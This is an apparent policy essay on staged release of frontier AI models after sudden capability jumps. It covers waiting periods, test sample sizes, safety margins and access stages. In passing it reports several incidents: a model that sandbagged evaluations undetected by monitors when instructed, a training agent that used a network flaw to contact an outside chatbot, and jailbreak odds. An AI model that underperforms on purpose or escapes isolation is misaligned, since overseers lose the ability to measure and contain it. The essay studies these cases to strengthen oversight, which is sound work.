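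When a developer's model first reaches High, the developer will often have tests that separate ordinary models from High ones, but a Critical model may get full marks on them. The developer then can't tell whether its model has also reached Critical until it builds harder tests, which takes months, as AISI found with Zero Energy.

A model that crosses thresholds in both hacking and biology at once needs two sets of classifiers, two groups of expert testers and two programmes for vetted users. A plan that gives the safety team enough time to prepare for one field may not give it enough for both.

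More frequent tests reduce these problems but don't remove them. A developer must decide which checkpoints to test, and running a full set of expert tests on every checkpoint would be slow and expensive. This is one reason several proposals in late 2026 focused on slowing the next step to leave time for testing.

### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that developers should slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government power to pace development. Amodei opposes a general pause because he believes it would be unworkable, would delay great benefits and could let authoritarian states take the lead.

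The speed limit is the part most relevant to jumps. Amodei suggests that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Leading models already write much of their developers' code. If each new model speeds up work on its successor, jumps could become larger or come sooner, while safety tests still take weeks. Waiting would set a minimum time between one jump and its effect on the next.

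Whether the wait applies depends on what counts as "much stronger". A developer could avoid it by releasing a series of models that each improve a little. A rule could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a full wait. Anthropic is starting with a voluntary two-week wait, which is far shorter than Amodei proposed and probably too short to reveal problems that appear only in long use.

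*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives a more detailed version. A developer would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The wait would initially be 10 days and might later rise to 90.

The rule would apply to a whole model family as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to finish its waiting period. This makes it one of the few proposals that respond directly to the size of a jump. A developer that wrongly judged its model exempt would face a penalty. An auditor could allow early use of one checkpoint in an emergency.

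If Anthropic had filed the hash of the early Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day its staff began using the model, a 10-day rule would have delayed them until 6 March, and a 90-day rule until 25 May, well after the public announcement. With the longer wait, testers might have found some of the reckless behaviour that the 24-hour review missed, but only if they had spent the extra days testing the model on realistic work.

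Annawang would let the developer keep training during the wait. A ban on training would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. It would also let new methods accumulate unused, which could make the next jump bigger. The drawback of allowing training is that a much more capable successor might be ready by the time the wait ends.

Amodei is open to limiting the computing power companies use for AI research but, Johnson reports, prefers to block the training and release of new models until matching safeguards exist. He thinks this approach rewards developers for making their models safer. Under a new law, a federal body called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could decide when a pause is needed. Such a law would establish who can stop a model far more clearly than any company policy does.

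### OpenAI's call for shared thresholds

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and company president Greg Brockman published on 30 November, proposes limits on how capable AI can become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

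OpenAI suggests perplexity as one measure of progress. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and comes directly from the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2.2, the threshold in Du and colleagues' experiments, gives a perplexity of about 9. This means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

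Perplexity has advantages as a shared measure. It takes little compute to calculate and saturates less easily than a benchmark. It also usually changes smoothly, so it could show progress before a new ability appears. Developers would need to use the same unpublished text and adjust for differences in how their models split it into tokens.

However, perplexity is a poor measure of sharp jumps. Like loss, it can improve smoothly while a particular skill rises suddenly. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A threshold based only on perplexity could therefore miss a jump like the one on Firefox. It would work better for triggering dangerous-capability tests than for replacing them.

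OpenAI has yet to propose where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026) concludes in a commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, that the plan amounts to having no limits. That is harsh for an opening proposal, but the plan can't yet stop a release without a specific limit and someone to check compliance.

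### Would these proposals work?

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to any scheme that lets a developer continue as long as auditors accept its safety argument. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Blocking deployment also doesn't stop thieves from stealing the company's research secrets.

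Westover's deeper objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them for approval. He expects this to end in "safetywashing", in which developers carry on as before with official approval.

Sharp jumps strengthen the argument that developers must be able to stop in time, since a developer may reach dangerous capabilities much sooner than it planned. Safety cases are still useful after a jump, because a developer that has to write down its assumptions lets outsiders check them against the next model's results. If a jump breaks those assumptions, work should stop until there is a new safety case, but no current law clearly requires that.

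In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the head of a leading AI company should set the pace at all, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his first essay. A similar doubt applies to OpenAI, which would help choose both the thresholds and the measure of progress.

Amodei acknowledges that his company's support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself. A rich company can afford audits, waiting periods and embedded evaluators more easily than a new rival can. If the largest developers also decide what counts as safe, they could slow competitors while approving their own models.

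The charge is plausible but incomplete, because a fixed wait after a large jump would set back the leading developer most. Some details of Amodei's plan also count against it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they comply with AI regulations. Mowshowitz supports both positions but considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate".

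A narrow rule would reduce the risk of capture. It could exempt small developers by applying only to models above a high level of ability, and it could leave the final decision to a public body with its own testers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. Without enough staff and computing power to test a new model within the waiting period, such a body would have to rely on the developer's own results.

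## How should a staged release plan for the next jump?

Nobody knows how large the next jump will be, so a release plan has to work for a range of sizes. The five steps below draw on what developers already do and what researchers have proposed. The last column is inferred from the cases of 2026 rather than taken from either.

| Step | Established practice | Researchers' proposals | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
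| 1. Test checkpoints early | Tests during training, before staff use and before release | Manage risks before the final training run | Choose the number of attempts from the success rate to rule out |
| 2. Set a safety margin | Some developers prepare before a model reaches a threshold | Thresholds well below expert level | Size the margin from the trend plus a past surprise |
| 3. Plan for unclear results | OpenAI has treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule it out | Thresholds that testers can measure and agree on | Pause first, then investigate, with a deadline |
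| 4. Tie access to evidence | Vetted users first, then a public version with safeguards | Match access to a defender's skill and importance | Write down what would widen, narrow or end access |
| 5. Set the length of each stage | Mostly case by case | Calculate a period of access for defenders only | Base it on patching and on rivals' arrival |

### Step 1: test checkpoints before staff use them

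METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists tests during training, before deployment and after deployment as usual parts of company policies. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk management work before the final training run, when it burdens the developer least.

A staged release needs a separate check before staff use the new model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that when an OpenAI model leaves its isolated research environment, it can reach the internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk.

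OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block internal use. It also simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in these simulations as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests built from real work may catch some of the problems that Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed.

Developers can also use their public safeguards internally. OpenAI tested the safeguards that were on its public models at the time of the Hugging Face break-in and concluded that they would have prevented it. But some hacking tests only work with safeguards off, and for those developers have to rely on isolation and monitoring.

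The number of attempts should depend on the success rate that the developer wants to rule out. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, the developer can rule out a success rate of p with 95% confidence when

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

which means that n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

| Success rate to rule out | Failures in a row needed | Cost at $10 a run |
|---|---|---|
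| 10% | 29 | $290 |
| 5% | 59 | $590 |
| 1% | 299 | $2,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $29,950 |

The $10 figure is AISI's average for its shorter hacking tasks, and longer attacks cost far more. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on the Zero Energy network had a median cost of $429. At that price, 299 attempts would cost about $128,000.

If the model succeeds once, a developer needs 473 attempts in total to rule out a 1% success rate. The developer should also set the number of attempts before testing starts, because a tester who can stop whenever the results look reassuring will tend to underestimate the model.

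A 1% limit may still be too high if attackers can try many times. Suppose a developer wants an attacker with 100 attempts to have less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 0.05%, and showing that takes roughly 5,800 test attempts, all of them failures. In general, the tester needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker.

Most developers can't afford that for long tasks, so they should also record partial progress and use many different problems. They can run a small set of tests at regular points in training, then the full set before staff start using the model and again on the exact version they plan to release.

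These numbers don't help if the model fails on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform strategically in evaluations, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI has not reported Astra doing this unprompted, but evaluators now need a second kind of evidence besides a run of 299 failures, such as a check on whether the model improves after further training on the same kind of task.

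### Step 2: set a safety margin

A safety margin should cover the growth a developer expects before its next model and some that it doesn't expect. If time horizons double every d months, the next model arrives in g months, and that model turns out to be s months ahead of the trend, the horizon grows by a factor of

2^((g + s)/d)

Suppose d is 4.7 months, as in AISI's February estimate, and the next model arrives in 4 months. For the surprise, we can use both 7 months, Epoch AI's estimate of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of trend, and 13 months, the upper end of the confidence interval. The last column assumes that strong safeguards must be in place once a model's time horizon reaches 20 hours.

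| Surprise | Growth from the trend | Extra growth from the surprise | Total growth | Start preparing at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 times | – | 1.8 times | 11 hours |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | About 5 times | 4 hours |
| 13 months | 1.8 times | 6.8 times | About 12 times | 1.6 hours |

This is an illustration, because it combines a doubling time from AISI's hacking tasks with a surprise from Epoch AI's combined index. The trend may also be out of date. With the more recent doubling times of 67 to 91 days, four months of ordinary progress would multiply the horizon by 2.5 to 3.5.

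The margin must also allow time to build safeguards. In the 7-month example, a model just below 4 hours triggers no preparation. The next model could come close to 20 hours, leaving the developer four months before the one after it. If the safeguards take six months, the developer must hold that later model back for two months or use a wider margin from the start. A margin that covers two generations and one 7-month surprise would be about ninefold.

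*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests the simpler rule of staying well below the level of human experts, for example by setting a threshold halfway there. On a time-horizon scale, half the expert level is only one doubling away from it. That margin would cover four months of growth at AISI's February rate but leave almost no room for a larger jump than expected.

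*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing at the dangerous capability level and within a margin of it. A developer with only very hard tests will see zeros until a model suddenly passes, and one with only easy tests will see perfect scores.

The drawback of a wide margin is that it may already include every leading model. In the 13-month example, preparation starts at 1.6 hours, and AISI put the leading models at roughly two hours even with its small token budget. A developer then can't use the margin to decide when to start preparing, and has to keep safeguards ready at all times. Coulton reported that OpenAI made a similar decision in December 2025, when it chose to plan as though new models could pose a High risk. For a leading developer, this is probably the right way to handle the risk of hacking.

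### Step 3: decide in advance what an unclear result triggers

Developers often argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing severe harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this an inability argument and says it no longer justifies deployment once a model reaches a dangerous threshold. If capability tests give an unclear result, the developer can't rely on this argument and may not yet have evidence that its safeguards work.

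A rule for unclear results needs a measurable threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* asks that experts looking at the same results agree on whether the model has crossed it. Many company thresholds don't meet this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored an earlier Anthropic policy at 25% for quantitative thresholds. Only one of the policy's thresholds was precise, and Anthropic had not explained how it would measure that one.

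The rule can be simple if the threshold is measurable. Suppose a developer wants to act if a model could succeed in 10% of attempts. Two successes in 100 attempts would be a clear pass, because the true rate is probably below about 6%. Eight in 100 would be unclear, because the true rate could be as high as 14%. Zero in 10 would also be unclear, because the rate could be as high as 26%. Without a rule, a developer in a hurry might find zero successes in 10 reassuring.

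OpenAI tightened security in response to Astra in August without waiting for proof, and this is a useful model for what should follow. It also promised recommended security controls for the outside groups that would test the model. When it moved paused work into more secure environments, it put safety and alignment work first, which is sensible because that work is most likely to resolve the doubt.

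OpenAI needed 25 days to confirm its suspicion. A plan could allow 30 days and, if the question is still unresolved, treat the threshold as crossed for both release and internal use. Otherwise a developer could leave the question open until it decides under commercial pressure.

Some unclear results need a response within minutes. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training used a flaw in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

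The monitors were fast, and OpenAI can now halt a job in under a minute, so the main remaining delay is the time staff take to decide. If a model may have escaped isolation, staff should pause the job first and investigate afterwards. A false alarm then wastes a few hours of computing time.

### Step 4: tie each stage of access to evidence

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out three approaches to giving defenders an advantage, which it calls differential access. Developers promote wide use of low-risk abilities. They manage access to medium-risk ones and favour certain defenders. They deny access to the most dangerous abilities by default and make exceptions only for a select few.

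Under the proposal, the choice also depends on how safely the defender could use the model and how much others depend on the defender's security. A large browser maker does well on both. Others depend on a small hospital's security too, but the hospital may not be able to protect a powerful hacking tool. In such cases, the model's operator could attack the hospital's systems on its behalf and report the weaknesses, so the hospital never needs direct access to the model.

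Developers should also check who is missing from the first group. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think-tank briefing on the April launch, noted that Project Glasswing seemed to leave out major makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell. Anthropic later added many partners in power and water, but those partners rely on equipment makers for fixes.

The stages in the next table follow current practice fairly closely, but the conditions are inferred. A developer would need to replace general terms such as "serious" with numbers.

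| Stage | Evidence needed to begin | Reasons to narrow or end access |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated research | The developer's strongest models fail to break the isolation | Any unplanned contact with the internet |
| Staff use | This checkpoint passes tests of ability and alignment | Monitors miss a serious incident |
| Outside testers and selected defenders | The developer can identify each user, log the work and cut off one user without the rest | A stolen account, a leaked flaw or work on an unauthorised target |
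| More defenders, through tools that only report flaws | Maintainers can handle the extra reports | The backlog of serious unpatched flaws keeps growing |
| Public, with safeguards | Testers find no broad jailbreak within an agreed time, and serious flaws meet a patching target | A jailbreak gives users abilities that other public models lack |
| Open weights | The model is acceptable without any safeguards | Access can't be withdrawn |

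Each stage should produce evidence for the next. OpenAI paused its model for long-running tasks after safety failures and later restored limited staff access, as Tarre reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026). OpenAI learned from the failures, among other things, that a sequence of actions can produce a result nobody would approve even when each action looks acceptable by itself, so its new monitors examine entire sequences.

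A developer needs to be able to limit access without cutting off every user. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes offering the most capable models only with identity checks, logs and a way to revoke access, so that someone is accountable for each use. With better identity records, Anthropic could have responded more narrowly to the government's order in June, but those records would also have given the company, and possibly the government, much more information about users.

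Someone other than the product team should judge whether the evidence is good enough to widen the release. The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic are obvious candidates. An opinion from them, published before each wider stage, would be more useful than a general report months later.

### Step 5: match the length of each stage to patching and to rivals

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) uses game theory to calculate how long defenders should have a new AI model before everyone else. In the game, a defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Each can attempt one step per week, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it uses.

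The average time for a step is one divided by its weekly success rate. The team's estimates for Mythos Preview give an attacker a 31% chance of finding a flaw in a given week and a 26% chance of then writing an exploit. An attacker with Mythos Preview therefore needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks

By the same calculation, a defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch, so if both sides get the model at the same time, the attacker usually finishes first. An attacker who still has Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks, so releasing the model to defenders first gives them a small lead, which withholding it from both sides does not.

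Landolt and colleagues calculated that the ideal head start for defenders with Mythos Preview would be 24 weeks, which would reduce the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. For each step between models, giving defenders a head start was the best choice in 80–95% of their simulations.

The general result is much more reliable than the specific figure of 168 days. The ideal head start falls to 84 days if there is one flaw to fix instead of two. Five AI "experts", all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates, and the team had to assume what delay costs the developer. The model also leaves out rival developers and public versions with safeguards, both of which affected what happened after April.

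In its results, the success rates for writing and testing patches had the greatest effect on attacks and on defenders' losses. A developer that funds maintainers to test fixes may therefore do more good than one that only reports more flaws to them.

Users can take much longer to install a fix than the model's maximum of nine weeks after release. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% applied patches monthly or more often. In most sectors, organisations patched quarterly or less often. If review and repair take five weeks and the next maintenance day is 13 weeks later, even a flaw found on the first day stays unpatched for 18 weeks.

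Attackers are also getting faster. IAPS reports that the average time between disclosure of a flaw and confirmed exploitation fell from 23 days in 2025 to 20 hours by April 2026. If these averages group flaws by disclosure date, they exaggerate the fall, because slower attacks on 2026 flaws haven't happened yet. The trend fits Anthropic's tests of how quickly models can turn a published fix into an exploit.

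A stage of restricted access should end when defenders have met a patching target or when attackers can get a similar ability elsewhere, whichever comes first. Suppose defenders need 18 weeks, a rival will probably release a comparable model after 13, and open models are 17 to 30 weeks behind. The developer could plan a review at week 13. If the rival's safeguards work well, the restriction is still useful and can continue. If they don't, or if an equally capable open model appears, continuing the restriction would provide little protection.

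A staged release should limit the dangerous ability where possible, instead of the whole model. Astra reached paying customers only days after the first organisations got access, which left too little time for patching, so the useful protection came from the longer limits on its hacking functions.

### What a wrong decision costs

A developer can mistakenly hold back a model whose capabilities have not jumped, or release one whose capabilities have. As an invented example, suppose holding any model back does 1 unit of harm, a missed jump does 20, and holding the model back prevents half of that 20. Holding back then prevents 10 units of harm if the model has jumped, so it is the better choice when the chance of a jump is above 10%.

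| Decision | Cost if the model has jumped | Cost if it has not |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 |
| Release as usual | 20 | 0 |

If p is the probability of a jump, the expected loss is 1 + 10p from holding back and 20p from releasing. Holding back has the smaller expected loss when p is above 10%, so a developer doesn't need to think a jump is likely before it holds back. An unclear result will often be reason enough, if the developer can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold.

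A false alarm harms others as well as the developer, because limits on hacking also block some defensive work. If that raised the harm of holding back from 1 to 4 units, the developer should hold back only when p is above 40%.

Missing a jump can also delay developers' own work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had to stop running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then checked each kind of work before restarting it, and says the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays". Better isolation beforehand might have taken less time and money.

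The right level of caution differs between stages. Delaying staff access by a week does relatively little harm, so a small probability of a jump can justify it. An open-weight release can't be reversed, so the developer should act on an even smaller probability before making one.

### Objections to staged release

**Competitors may not wait.** A careful developer may lose customers to a rival that releases a similar model at once, without making the public any safer. According to Fudan University, Anthropic has argued that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI predicts that advanced hacking ability will almost certainly become available worldwide.

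This is a strong argument against long stages but a weaker one against short stages, because restricting a release for a few weeks can still help defenders who control their own code and can update users automatically. The first three steps also protect a developer's own systems, so they benefit it whatever its rivals do. But if every company shortens its stages to match the fastest, only common rules can prevent a race. In June, Amodei asked for mandatory tests covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

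**A long restricted stage concentrates power.** The developer decides which organisations get better security, and its own staff can keep using the model. Government approval doesn't solve this, because officials may favour some companies or exclude foreign defenders.

Staged release also creates a security risk. *Asymmetry by Design* warns of an "offensive overhang", in which attackers get similar tools from elsewhere while defenders go without. It would help if the developer published entry criteria, offered an appeals process and set a date on which the restriction ends unless the developer justifies extending it. These measures would not remove the developer's advantage, so this objection becomes stronger the longer a stage lasts.

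**Safeguards may fail after release.** Even with a 91.5% refusal rate, Astra would have a 59% chance of complying at least once if an attacker made ten independent attempts with the same odds. Real attempts aren't independent, and other safeguards stand behind the refusals, but a persistent attacker clearly has better odds than the 8.5% implied for a single attempt.

Developers therefore have to keep looking for misuse after release. 日本時事新聞 describes how OpenAI uses AI agents and human checks to find harmful users, and how it can link evidence from several accounts. If a developer finds a serious jailbreak, it can restrict the affected function while it builds a fix. But it can't recall an exploit that someone has already written, so being able to withdraw a model is a poor substitute for testing its safeguards before release.

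**A developer cannot recall open weights.** An open release is the hardest case for this plan because it rules out most of the tools in step 4. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls for a safety margin especially for these models, and advises against relying on safeguards when setting thresholds. A developer should test the model as an attacker could use it, retrained to stop refusing and given a large token budget. The margin must also cover the better scaffolds people will build after release.

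*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that nobody should be able to download the most capable models freely. That would protect defenders' head start, but it would also stop outside researchers from studying these models in full and leave organisations dependent on a few suppliers. Where open models already match a new one, *Asymmetry by Design* suggests promoting access for defenders, since restricting the new model would keep little from attackers.

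An open developer faces a difficult decision when it is about to make a jump that no open model has made before. The safest option is to wait until defenders have patched the flaws the model can find, but the developer may earn nothing by waiting. Releasing the weights sooner would end the useful part of every other company's restricted stage, so closed developers should plan for the release date even though they can't control it.
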